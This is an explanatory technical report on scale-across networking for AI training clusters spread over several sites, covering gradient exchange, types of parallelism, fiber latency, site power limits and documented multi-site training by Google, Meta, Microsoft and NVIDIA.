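# Scale-across networking: linking data centers in different regions into one AI cluster

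## What Google, Cisco and Marvell are proposing

Scale-across networking connects AI chips in separate buildings, cities or regions so that they can work together on one job, usually training a large AI model. These chips are called accelerators, and the best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). For years, operators expanded clusters by adding accelerators to the same data center. The largest clusters now need more electricity and cooling than one site can easily supply, so operators have begun to spread a single cluster over several sites, with links fast enough for it to run as one machine.

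In *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, a Tom's Hardware news analysis published on 20 November 2026, Shilov (2026) reported that Google, Cisco and Marvell were targeting scale-across networks. He wrote that clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators were outgrowing single data centers. Faster chips alone no longer solve the problem, because power constraints, network congestion and communication overhead now limit the largest systems. Software also matters more once a data center is spread across several sites.

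Google runs its own AI jobs across several campuses. Cisco makes the routers and optical modules at each end of a long link, and Marvell makes the optical and switching chips that go into such equipment. Each company has described its own part of the work without mentioning a joint product. The closest connection between them is an unconfirmed report in *Marvell Scores Another Win After NVIDIA CEO's Trillion-Dollar Praise* (Saleem, 2026) that Google had picked Marvell to design a custom networking chip for its TPUs, but that project is separate from linking sites.

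Koley and Singh (2026), in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks*, argue that moving electrical power is far harder than moving data over fiber. Google therefore puts data centers where energy is available and pools them over the network, so it is not limited by the power available at any one site. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric*, add that very large training runs already cross sites over Jupiter, Google's general data-center network. Koley and Singh also report that traffic on Google's wide-area network grew tenfold between 2020 and 2025. That figure covers all traffic, including search, video and the serving of finished models, so it is weak evidence about multi-site training.

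Cisco executives Rakesh Chopra and Bill Gartner give the company's estimate that a 100-megawatt data center holds 60,000 to 70,000 high-performance GPUs, each drawing 700 watts or more. That is roughly 1.4 to 1.7 kilowatts per GPU, about twice what the chip itself draws; the rest goes to servers, networking, cooling and other overhead. Cisco sells routers for linking data centers, built on its P200 chip. It has an obvious interest in arguing that power limits make such links necessary, but buyers make the same argument. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) write in *ScaleAcross Explorer*, a paper from Meta and Harvard, that energy demands and grid constraints are forcing Meta's planned training runs into several regions.

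Marvell's proposal is the most ambitious. At the Computex 2026 trade show, its chief executive, Matt Murphy, predicted that optical links would connect data centers thousands of kilometers apart. He also predicted that optics would replace copper inside the data center, letting operators keep processors and memory in separate pools and combine them as each workload required. Tom's Hardware's *Marvell details vision of optically-interconnected data centers spanning across thousands of kilometers* (2026) pointed out that these two ideas cannot be combined. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km and back, while an accelerator reads its own memory in around a microsecond or less, so no processor can usefully treat memory that far away as its own. Operators could still use the long-distance links to synchronize campuses, replicate data and reach remote storage, which are the uses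 relevant to scale-across.

### Why accelerators in one job exchange data

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them over many thousands of steps. In each step, the accelerators run a batch of text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and work backward through the layers to find how each parameter should change to reduce that error. The result, called the gradient, has one entry for every parameter.

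Suppose that N accelerators each hold a copy of the model and each process a different share of the batch. Accelerator number i ends up with its own gradient, g_i. The standard update averages them all:

new parameters = old parameters − η × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_N) / N

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the change. If each accelerator applied only its own gradient instead of the average, the copies of the model would differ after a single step, and the cluster would be training N different models. So the gradients have to cross the network before the next step can use the new parameters. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* says more generally that GPUs must share their results to work synchronously on one run.

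A collective operation is a step in which many accelerators combine or exchange data. Averaging needs one called an all-reduce. If four accelerators hold the numbers 3, 5, 1 and 7, an all-reduce leaves each of them with the sum, 16. Real gradients have billions of entries, and software commonly does the all-reduce in two steps. A reduce-scatter adds up the lists but gives each of the four accelerators the totals for only a different quarter of the entries. An all-gather then shares those quarters so that every accelerator has the complete list.

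A collective operation finishes only when its slowest member does. Siman-Tov and Singh warn that one slow machine, called a straggler, can therefore hold back a whole cluster. A long link between two sites can make an entire site a straggler. Siman-Tov and Singh also say the traffic comes in synchronized bursts lasting milliseconds, because thousands of accelerators tend to reach the same point in the calculation at the same time.

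The amount of data that must cross that link depends on how engineers divide the job. In data parallelism, each accelerator or group of accelerators works on different batches, and they combine gradients once per step. This exchange is large because it grows with the number of parameters, but it is infrequent, and much of it can happen while the accelerators are still computing gradients for other layers.

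Pipeline parallelism gives each group a block of consecutive layers. When one group finishes its layers, it passes the intermediate results, called activations, to the next. During the backward pass, gradients travel in the opposite direction. The messages are smaller and go between neighboring groups, but the groups send them for every microbatch, a small portion of a batch that engineers split up to keep all the groups busy.

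Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside a single layer across accelerators. Each accelerator computes only part of the result, so they must combine their parts in a collective operation several times per layer. It is by far the most demanding of the three on the network.

Large jobs use all of these kinds of parallelism at once, usually with the shortest links carrying the kind that communicates most. Li and colleagues describe how Meta arranged training jobs of 100,000 GPUs. Tensor parallelism stayed within one zone of a building, as did context parallelism, which splits long passages of text, and expert parallelism, which spreads out the specialist sub-networks of some models. Pipeline parallelism ran between zones, and only data parallelism ran between buildings. With this arrangement, 11.3% of the traffic crossed between buildings.

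### Three layers of network

Those different needs have produced different networks. Chopra and Gartner compare each of them with data center interconnect (DCI), the older kind of link that joins data centers to one another and to their users. They put the bandwidth of the front-end network, which carries ordinary traffic between users, applications and cloud services, at about 7 times that of DCI, and the bandwidth of the networks that join accelerators far higher.

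| Layer | What it joins | Distance | Bandwidth compared with DCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | Accelerators within a rack | Up to 3 m, over copper | About 504 times |
| Scale-out | Racks within a data center | 100 m to 2 km, over optical fiber | About 56 times |
| Scale-across | Clusters at separate sites | From under 1 km to hundreds of km or more, depending on who defines it | Perhaps 14 times |

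Chopra and Gartner do not show how they arrived at the multiples, but the ratio between the top two rows, where scale-up has nine times the bandwidth of scale-out, looks about right. Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*, give a scale-up bandwidth of 6.4 terabits per second for each accelerator in Meta's MTIA 300 system, eight times the 800 gigabits per second that Cisco takes as the upper figure for a GPU's scale-out traffic.

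The last row is less certain. It relies on a separate Cisco estimate, reported by the analyst firm theCUBE Research, that scale-across needs up to 14 times the bandwidth of traditional wide-area networks. If that baseline is the same as DCI, which is not certain, a scale-across link has about a quarter of the bandwidth of the scale-out network behind it. The accelerators could then send about four times as much traffic as the link can carry, which engineers call oversubscription. A ratio of 1:4 would fit Meta's experience, since Li and colleagues give a range of about 1:3 to 1:8 between buildings in the same region and greater oversubscription between regions.

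Rakesh Kumar notes in a post for Cisco that no formal standard yet defines these networks. Companies use different distances. NVIDIA's *How to Connect Distributed Data Centers Into Large AI Factories* counts anything over 500 meters as scale-across, so two buildings on one campus can qualify. Vaidya (2026), in *Ethernet fabrics for AI Networking*, a set of slides from the chipmaker Broadcom, puts it at 1 to 100 km and at clusters of a million accelerators or more. Kumar divides it into campus links of up to several kilometers, metro links of up to tens of kilometers, and regional links of hundreds of kilometers and beyond. An announcement of a scale-across cluster therefore means little unless it gives the distance, because joining two regions is a different engineering problem from joining two halls a kilometer apart, which is a modest extension of what operators already do.

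Chopra and Gartner argue that scale-across differs from DCI in more than capacity, mostly because of the traffic it carries. DCI carries many small, largely independent flows between ordinary processors. A lost packet does little harm, and total traffic grows linearly. Scale-across carries a few enormous flows between accelerators. These flows last a long time and start and stop together, and total traffic is growing exponentially. Scale-across therefore needs more ports, which Cisco puts at 12,000 to 32,000, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 for DCI between the same two facilities.

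A training job normally survives dropped packets, although Cisco's Chopra and Gartner write that these flows cannot tolerate them without a full restart of the job. Training clusters generally use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving its processor, and RDMA can recover from lost packets. Li and colleagues identify the default recovery method as Go-Back-N, in which the sender retransmits everything from the missing packet onward. This wastes time, especially over a long link, but doesn't normally end the job. Operators face a restart when a link fails for long enough that the software gives up.

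### Where the term came from

NVIDIA introduced the term "scale-across" to a wide audience on 22 August 2025, when SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia expands AI capabilities with giga-scale networking and faster inference serving* (2025) reported the launch of Spectrum-XGS, an Ethernet product for linking data centers. insideHPC's *The AI Superfactory* (2025) treated the phrase as NVIDIA's own name for the technology, and Techzine's *Nvidia unveils Spectrum-XGS Ethernet for ‘scale-across’ data centers* credited NVIDIA with coining it. According to theCUBE Research's *NVIDIA Scaling AI Beyond the Walls of the Data Center*, the cloud company CoreWeave was to be among the first users.

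Broadcom (2025) had already announced on 4 August, two and a half weeks earlier, that it was shipping Jericho4, a router chip for distributed AI computing that can join more than a million accelerators across data centers. Bloomberg Law's *Broadcom Chip to Power AI by Linking Up Smaller Data Centers* (2025) presented it as a way for cloud companies to get more out of older, smaller facilities that are fairly close together. Converge Digest's *Google Unveils Next-Gen Network Design for the AI Era* (2025) reported from Google's cloud conference in April that Koley described the company's wide-area network design as treating continents as data centers.

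NVIDIA's term "scale across" still spread quickly. *Jericho4* (Wu, 2025), a Broadcom presentation recorded on 10 September, already used it for Broadcom's chip. By 2026 Google, Cisco and Meta had adopted it, and the trade press could define it in a single clause, as in Fierce Network's *Broadcom sees hyperscalers sidelining telcos for some scale across projects*.

It is harder to accept NVIDIA's claim that its product lets a network support a single large training job across separate data centers for the first time. Li and colleagues report that Meta had been running jobs of 100,000 GPUs across several buildings since it trained Llama 4, which it released in April 2025. Those buildings were far enough apart to meet NVIDIA's own threshold of 500 meters, but they were in the same region, so the claim may still hold for longer distances.

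### How distance turns into delay

Light travels at about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum. Glass slows it by a factor of roughly 1.5, to about 200,000 km per second in an optical fiber. One kilometer therefore takes 1/200,000 of a second, or 5 microseconds, which is also the figure that NVIDIA uses. The rest is multiplication:

| Length of fiber | One way | Round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 5 microseconds | 10 microseconds |
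| 100 km | 500 microseconds (0.5 ms) | 1 millisecond |
| 1,000 km | 5 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds |

These are minimum times, and better equipment cannot reduce them while the signal travels in ordinary glass. Real delays are longer because cables follow roads, railways and rights of way rather than a straight line, and every switch on the route adds a little delay.

How much a millisecond of delay matters depends on how often the job has to wait for it. Suppose engineers used tensor parallelism to split a 100-layer model between two sites, with four collectives per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each microbatch would then need 400 exchanges. The fiber would add at least 2 milliseconds per microbatch at 1 km and at least 200 milliseconds at 100 km, leaving the accelerators mostly idle during the longer delay. Data parallelism can hide much of the delay by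 starting the exchange for one layer while others are still being computed.

The same arithmetic shows roughly how far apart Meta's buildings were. Li and colleagues report that 99% of packets between buildings arrived within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 microseconds inside a building. Even if packets spent the full 85 microseconds in the fiber, the distance would be at most 17 km. The best-documented case of training on 100,000 accelerators across buildings therefore used short links. For longer distances, Li and colleagues rely on simulation and on a much smaller test cluster, which used spools of fiber up to 500 km long in place of a real link between two sites.

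### An example cluster

A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 accelerators is split equally between two sites connected by 100 km of fiber. It is training one model with a trillion parameters. Each accelerator has 800 gigabits per second of network bandwidth, the upper figure Cisco gives for a current GPU.

Each site has 50,000 accelerators, which could together send 40 petabits (40 million gigabits) per second to the other site if the link had enough capacity. A signal takes half a millisecond to cross the link and one millisecond to make the round trip. The model's parameters occupy 2 terabytes at two bytes each, a common format in training, and a full set of gradients in the same format occupies another 2 terabytes. The two sites would together draw about 140 to 170 megawatts, based on Cisco's ratio of accelerators to power.

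The number of accelerators is no longer unusual, since Meta has run jobs of that size. The distance is nearly six times 17 km, the farthest apart Meta's buildings could be given the delays it measured. Splitting the accelerators equally is a simplification, because the power available at each location would normally determine how many went there.

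## Deciding whether to build at one site or several

Cisco's main argument for splitting clusters rests on its ratio of accelerators to power. Chopra and Gartner of Cisco call power "the binding constraint" and write that the largest training clusters have outgrown what any single facility can support. That claim depends on how much power a cluster of a given size needs and how much the largest sites can supply, and both are now well above the figures Cisco uses.

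### From accelerators to megawatts

Many of the largest NVIDIA clusters use the GB200 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 Blackwell GPUs. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives about 140 kilowatts per rack at the company's Fairwater data centers. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a 2025 feasibility study by the research group Epoch AI, starts from a nominal 132 kilowatts per rack. It adds 10% for computing equipment outside the servers, then multiplies by 1.35 for cooling and other building overhead. This multiplier is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a site's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment.

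132 kW × 1.10 × 1.35 ≈ 196 kW per rack, or about 2.7 kW per GPU

One hundred thousand GPUs fill 1,389 racks. Their computing equipment draws about 202 megawatts (the IT power), and the whole site needs about 272 megawatts. Better or worse cooling changes the total by some tens of megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses a default PUE at peak load of 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others. Those values give site totals of 242 and 282 megawatts.

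Cisco's ratio gives only 143 to 167 megawatts for the same number of GPUs. A 100-megawatt site can power about 37,000 GPUs in current racks, a little over half of the 60,000 to 70,000 that Chopra and Gartner estimate. Most of the gap comes from the chip, because they start from 700 watts per GPU, the rating of NVIDIA's H100 from 2022. Their article also gives 80 to 150 kilowatts for a rack of GPU servers, and a 150-kilowatt rack with 72 GPUs uses more than 2 kilowatts per GPU, not counting cooling. With current racks, each of the example cluster's two sites therefore needs about 136 megawatts.

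### What one site can already hold

Cisco understates how much power a large cluster needs, but it understates how much one site can supply by far more. Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking puts New Carlisle, the Indiana campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, follows at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the Colossus 2 estimate were 1.4 times too high, the site would still have 676 megawatts, more than three times what 100,000 GPUs need. At 946 megawatts, it could run about 470,000 of them.

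100,000 accelerators do not by themselves require a second site. Shilov reported in November 2026 that clusters above that size are outgrowing single data centers, but this describes many operators' existing buildings better than it describes the limit of what anyone can build.

That limit is also rising quickly. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s to 760,000 in May 2026. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin is on course to have 2,263 megawatts of IT power in 2028, enough for 1.1 million GPUs in today's racks. Four other sites in Epoch AI's ranking should pass 1,500 megawatts by the end of that year.

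Demand is growing too. In 2025 Epoch AI forecast that the largest training run in 2027 could use about 2.5 million H100 equivalents. Epoch now projects that around the end of 2027, a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will have 3.5 million and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana will have 3.7 million. If they open on time, either site could hold the world's largest training run, provided its owner used most of the site for it. Owners often don't, because they also use the same buildings to serve finished models to users.

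Whether a cluster is at one site depends on how "site" is defined. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are near each other, with 10 km as a rule of thumb, even if no network connects them. Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* (2025) reported that the full 5-gigawatt Hyperion campus would span the distance from lower Manhattan to Central Park. A cluster that filled the campus would be at a single site in Epoch AI's ranking, but it would also be a scale-across cluster by NVIDIA's threshold of 500 meters.

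### What limits a site

The slowest step is often the grid connection. Epoch AI's feasibility study put the processing time for US requests of 200 megawatts or more at over 55 months. That figure is from 2025 and may have changed, but it is far longer than the roughly two years Epoch AI allows for constructing a building at Fairwater. Splitting the example cluster in two would put each half at 136 megawatts, below that threshold.

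Developers can avoid part of the queue for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of no AI data center with plans for more than a gigawatt of off-grid power, and it treated this power as a stopgap until the grid connection was ready. Months later, Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that developers of the largest proposed campuses, at several gigawatts each, intended to build and run their own off-grid supply. Uptime Intelligence has identified more than 350 announced campuses above 100 megawatts since early 2021, many of which may never open. A gigawatt of gas generation also needs a large pipeline, which adds delays.

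Substations step down the grid's voltage before power reaches the racks. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) tracks that campus through satellite images, which show substations being built alongside the second and third buildings and another in the northern part of the site. High-voltage lines also limit how much power a site can receive, but the highest-capacity corridors in the United States carry 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances, so they constrain only the very largest plans.

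Cooling needs grow in proportion to power use, because nearly all the electricity that a chip uses becomes heat. At Colossus 2, Epoch AI (2026) expects fixed equipment to provide about 1,390 megawatts of cooling capacity for some 1,500 megawatts of computing, and suggests that mobile coolers could supply the rest. An operator that can get the power can usually buy the coolers, although they take up land and use electricity. Water is a constraint mainly for systems that cool by evaporation. At Fairwater, Microsoft circulates liquid in a closed loop, whose first fill takes as much water as 20 homes use in a year and is designed to last at least six years. A very large chiller plant removes the loop's heat, so saving water this way uses some extra electricity. On this evidence, cooling seldom forces a company to find a second site if it can get enough power at the first.

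A large site needs a single stretch of land close to high-capacity power lines. Microsoft has changed its Wisconsin plan to fit nine buildings into the second part of the campus.

Local opposition has become a bigger obstacle in 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March, roughly matching the whole of 2025. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting one. The group's figures fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The totals mix cancellations with delays, and Data Center Watch sells its research on political risk, but they show a clear rise over two years. By September, governments were restricting data centers before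 developers had proposed any, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Its examples included a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers in New York.

Operating sites also face opposition. Residents near Fairwater Wisconsin brought a class action against Microsoft over noise, light and dust (Cawley, 2026, *The 'world's most powerful AI data center' hit with massive class-action lawsuit*). A company with several smaller sites loses less when one community refuses, but it has to win approval in more places and get additional permits for the fiber between them.

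### When a second site becomes necessary

The arithmetic for GB200 racks gives a rough guide to the size at which one site is no longer enough:

| GPUs | IT power | Whole site, at a PUE of 1.35 | Largest comparable single sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 101 MW | 136 MW | Common among large AI campuses |
| 100,000 | 202 MW | 272 MW | Abilene has four times the IT power |
| 500,000 | 1,008 MW | 1,361 MW | New Carlisle, at 1,037 MW |
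| 1 million | 2,017 MW | 2,723 MW | None yet; Fairwater Wisconsin from 2028 |
| 3.7 million | 7,400 MW | 10,000 MW | None in Epoch AI's ranking |

A company that controls one of the few gigawatt campuses will need a second site somewhere above 500,000 GPUs in 2026, and perhaps above a million in 2028. Newer chips will change how many GPUs a site can run, but not how much power it has. Most operators reach their limit with far fewer GPUs. A cloud company whose largest building has 100 megawatts must split any job of more than about 37,000 GPUs or wait for a bigger power connection. Splitting the job mostly saves time in that case. It also lets a company use GPUs it has already installed in different places. Microsoft gives this as one purpose of its network, which joins several generations of its supercomputers.

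Epoch AI studied the feasibility of a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 data centers, each beside an existing gas power plant in the eastern half of the United States. Each plant had between 300 and 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km ring of fiber would connect the data centers. The run would train a model with 72 trillion parameters in 100 days, with every site processing its own share of each batch.

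Epoch AI checked whether the sites could exchange gradients quickly enough. At this scale, one training step lasts about five seconds. Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second for the exchange, which would lengthen the run by only five days even if all computing stopped during it. The gradients contain 72 trillion entries of 16 bits each, or about 1.15 petabits. A link of 6 petabits per second can send them in about 190 milliseconds, and the trip around the ring adds 24 milliseconds, bringing the total to just under 220.

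Epoch AI estimated that that network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million to buy and bury the fiber and $120 million for switches. This would add less than 1% to the cost of constructing the data centers, which is about $90 billion. The GPU racks would cost another $150 billion.

The estimate is probably too low, because its list of costs omits the optical transceivers that send and receive the light. A link of 6 petabits per second needs 7,500 channels at 800 gigabits per second, with a transceiver at each end of every channel, so the 23 links need about 345,000 transceivers. At an illustrative $5,000 each, they would cost $1.7 billion, four times Epoch AI's price for the entire network. Even then, the total would be a little over 2% of the construction cost, so the price of a network is still a poor reason to reject a split on this scale.

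The stronger objections concern complexity. Long links add points of failure, and software must schedule work and save progress across all the sites. A company must also handle several permitting systems and find skilled workers in each place. Epoch AI adds that a single campus is safer if training methods change, because any method that works across distant sites also works within one, while a new method might need too much communication to work across several.

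On the other hand, utilities often prefer several modest contracts to one large one, because they worry that an AI company might default and leave them with equipment that nobody else needs. Smaller loads also put less strain on the stability of the grid, which has a good deal of unused capacity. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the US grid could take 76 gigawatts of new data centers if those data centers agreed to reduce their power use for about 22 hours a year.

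Epoch AI expected companies to get as much power as they could at each site and to split training across sites only when they had no better option. It thought single sites would grow to about a gigawatt and that companies would prefer several sites for anything above 10 gigawatts. Events so far fit well with the prediction that companies would get as much power as possible at each site. New Carlisle has already passed a gigawatt, and the plans for 2028 go far beyond that.

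### Choosing the distance

A company that decides to split a cluster must then choose how far apart to put the sites. Kumar's campus, metro and regional tiers for Cisco include distances but not how much power a company would gain at each tier. Epoch AI's list of 23 gas plants includes their coordinates, so it can be used to roughly illustrate the gain. The plant with the most spare capacity has 779 megawatts.

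| Tier | Plants from Epoch AI's list | Combined spare capacity | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | Red Oak and Sayreville, New Jersey, about 1 km apart | 895 MW | About 0.01 ms, round trip |
| Metro | Elgin, Rocky Road, Calumet and Crete, around Chicago, up to 90 km apart | 1,610 MW | Up to 0.9 ms, round trip |
| Regional | All 23, on a 4,800 km ring | 10,031 MW | 24 ms, once around the ring |

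The distances for the first two tiers are straight lines, so real fiber routes would be longer. Epoch AI also doubts that these plants would provide so much capacity, but the pattern is still informative. A second site on the same campus adds little power, because it normally depends on the same transmission lines and the same utility. It does add room for buildings and coolers, with almost no added delay. Using sites across a metro area gives access to other substations and sometimes other local governments, and adds up to about a millisecond of delay. The regional tier gives the widest choice of utilities, grid operators and state laws, but a trip around the 4,800 km ring takes about 2,400 times as long as a round trip between the two New Jersey plants.

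The example cluster's 100 km separation falls between Kumar's metro and regional tiers. Power supply alone would not require that separation, since even the smallest plant on the list has 307 megawatts to spare and the whole cluster needs only 272.

### Who has split training, and how far apart

Google has the longest public record of training released models across sites. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that the company trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, across several sites and several clusters within those sites. According to Lockwood's *Multicluster training*, each group of 4,096 TPUs held a full copy of the model, and the groups combined their gradients through data parallelism. Google did something similar for its next generations, and the Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes synchronous training on multiple pods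 of 8,960 TPUs in multiple data centers.

Google has not published how far apart the buildings used to train Gemini 2.5 were. In its feasibility study, Epoch AI estimated that the training took 2 to 20 pods, drawing 20 to 200 megawatts in total, with 40 as the central value. It guessed that the pods sat in two to four nearby buildings, possibly all on one campus in New Albany, Ohio. If that is right, Google did not split the job because it lacked power at a single site. It may have split it to use pods where it already had them.

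OpenAI also trained a released model, GPT-4.5, in more than one data center. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance of such training, notes that the distances between the data centers are not public either. Lockwood quotes a paper he attributes to OpenAI about stabilizing power in training clusters. It mentions jobs that fill several data centers "in the same grid", but a single US grid can cover dozens of states, so the data centers could still be far apart.

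Meta's case is the best documented. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster in New Albany with hundreds of thousands of GPUs. They are spread across conventional data centers, newer buildings designed for AI and quickly erected temporary structures, all joined by miles of fiber. Meta has finished the first phase and used it to train its Muse models, including Muse Wonder, which it released in October 2026. It plans to reach about a million GPUs. The whole cluster is in one region, and Epoch AI counts it as a single data center, so it is evidence for the campus tier but provides little evidence about training between cities.

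Microsoft has the longest link between large training sites. Its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles (1,130 km) apart, according to GeekWire, so a signal takes at least 11 milliseconds to make the round trip. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that the company chose a distant second site because of land and power. By Epoch AI's mid-2026 estimates, the two campuses together have computing power equal to about 1.2 million H100s, slightly more than Epoch AI projects for Colossus 2.

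Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had linked the two sites, but only Atlanta was then operating. Epoch AI estimates that Wisconsin began operating in April 2026, and WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reported in June that the company had finished its first data center there. Microsoft expects the second in 2028, a year later than Epoch AI's estimate. Microsoft's announcements name no model that it trained across both sites. In the 2025 announcement, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its Azure cloud business, said that "nobody's really run into" the problem of training across regions yet because nobody had reached sufficient scale.

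In May 2025 NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers a similar distance apart, 1,000 km, according to Epoch AI's feasibility study. Meta is at an earlier stage. In October 2025 Dan Rabinovitsj, a Meta vice president, told an industry conference that the company would spread clusters over regions hundreds of kilometers apart, and that this would require changes at every level, down to the transistors in its own chips.

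## Dividing a training job between sites

Engineers who split a training job between distant sites must choose which traffic crosses the long link. In its 100,000-GPU jobs, Meta ran data parallelism between buildings and kept the other kinds of parallelism inside each building, because the kinds differ in how much data they send and how often. The figures below assume that the sites stay synchronized, so the split job updates the model exactly as a single site would. Methods such as DiLoCo reduce traffic by letting each site train for many steps between synchronizations, but this changes how the model is updated.

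### What each kind of parallelism would send

Suppose the example model has 100 layers and a width of 16,384, so it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as 16,384 numbers between layers. Suppose also that each training step covers 30 million tokens. Li and colleagues put the critical batch size of recent models, beyond which larger batches bring little benefit, at tens of millions of tokens. At two bytes per number, the activations for the whole batch at one point in the model occupy about 1 TB.

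Tensor parallelism combines a set of activations of that size about four times per layer. If each site held half of every layer, the link would carry about 400 TB each way per step. A link of 9 petabits per second could move that in 0.36 seconds, so an operator could in principle buy enough capacity. The main obstacle is delay, because 100 km of fiber adds 200 milliseconds or more to every microbatch. The accelerators can do very little other work during that time, since a layer's next calculation needs the combined result.

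Expert parallelism is no easier to split between sites. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router in each layer sends every token to a few specialist sub-networks, called experts. Tokens travel to the accelerators that hold their experts, the results travel back, and the backward pass repeats both trips. With eight experts per token, half of them at the other site, the link would carry about 800 TB each way per step. Sending only one copy of each token across, and adding up the results before returning them, would still leave about 200 TB. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025), a study from ETH Zürich, notes that this traffic is also dynamic, since it depends on the router's choices.

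Pipeline parallelism uses the link only where one site's layers end and the other's begin. Each direction carries about 1 TB per step, split into one message per microbatch. While a group of accelerators waits for a message, it can work on other microbatches, which hides the delay as long as enough microbatches are in progress.

Data parallelism sends the example model's 2 TB of gradients in each direction once per step, regardless of batch size. According to Li and colleagues, only the first layer's exchange has no computation to overlap with, because the backward pass ends at that layer.

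| Parallelism | How often it communicates | Traffic each way per step in the example | Can computation hide the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | About 4 times per layer, for every microbatch | About 400 TB | Very little of it |
| Expert | 4 times per layer, for every microbatch | About 200 to 800 TB | Some of it |
| Pipeline | Twice per microbatch | About 1 TB | Most of it, with enough microbatches |
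| Data | Once per step, layer by layer | 2 TB | Nearly all of it |

Only pipeline and data parallelism are realistic over a long link. Data parallelism is usually the first choice, even though it sends twice as much data here as pipeline parallelism, because it seldom makes an accelerator wait. It also leaves each site with complete copies of the model.

### Adding up gradients in two levels

Suppose the example job trains 20 copies of the model, ten at each site, with 5,000 accelerators per copy. If every copy sent its own gradients to the other site, 20 TB would cross the link in each direction. A two-level all-reduce adds the gradients within each site first and sends only the sum, which cuts the traffic to 2 TB in each direction.

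Each accelerator starts with gradients for its own share of the model, 200 million entries, and nine others at the same site hold gradients for the same entries from different text. The exchange then has three steps:

1. Within each site, the ten accelerators do a reduce-scatter. Each ends up with the site's totals for 20 million entries, which occupy 40 MB.
2. Each accelerator exchanges its 40 MB with a counterpart at the other site, and both add the two sets together. Across 50,000 pairs, this comes to 2 TB each way.
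3. Within each site, the ten accelerators do an all-gather, so that each has the final totals for all 200 million entries.

Every copy of the model can then make the same update. With the numbers 3, 5, 1 and 7 from the earlier example, one site would add 3 and 5, and the other would add 1 and 7. Each would then send its total of 8 to the other, so both would reach 16.

The traffic each site sends grows slowly as a company adds sites. In an efficient all-reduce, each of N participants moves 2 × (N − 1)/N times the size of the list, according to *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026). If each site counts as one participant, two sites send 2 TB each, four send 3 TB each, and no site would need to send more than 4 TB, however many sites there were.

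NVIDIA used this method in its 1,000 km test, which linked data centers in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. It trained Nemotron-4 340B first on 3,072 GPUs at one site, then on 1,536 at each of the two. The round trip between sites took 21 milliseconds, about twice the minimum for that distance. The split job still ran at over 96% of the single-site speed, partly because software broke the exchange into chunks and sent them during computation. This is strong evidence that delay alone need not make synchronous training much slower. The evidence is weaker for 100,000 accelerators, because a larger cluster finishes the same batch sooner and has less time to overlap the exchange with computation.

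The method can require extra memory. In the version Li and colleagues tested, one copy in each group acted as leader and had to hold a complete gradient. When they trained a dense model (one without separate experts) of 17 billion parameters on 64 GPUs, they had to halve the microbatch to make room. The two-level exchange was slightly slower than Meta's usual method at moderate oversubscription but 6.83% faster at 1:16. They expect the memory requirement to matter less in very large jobs, which will probably need microbatches of a single sequence anyway.

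### How much capacity the gradients need

The 2 TB that each site sends is 16 terabits. The time to send it, before delay and overhead, is 16 terabits divided by the link's capacity. For comparison, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a normal step at Meta takes about 20 seconds at this scale.

| Capacity each way | Time to send 16 terabits | Share of a 20-second step |
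|---|---|---|
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 80% |
| 100 terabits per second | 0.16 seconds | 0.8% |
| 9 petabits per second | About 2 milliseconds | About 0.01% |

Chen and colleagues estimate the time for an exchange between two sites as two one-way delays plus the sending time. At 100 km, the two delays add a total of 1 millisecond, which is negligible on the slower links. On a 9-petabit link, sending the data takes only 2 milliseconds, so more capacity would save almost no time.

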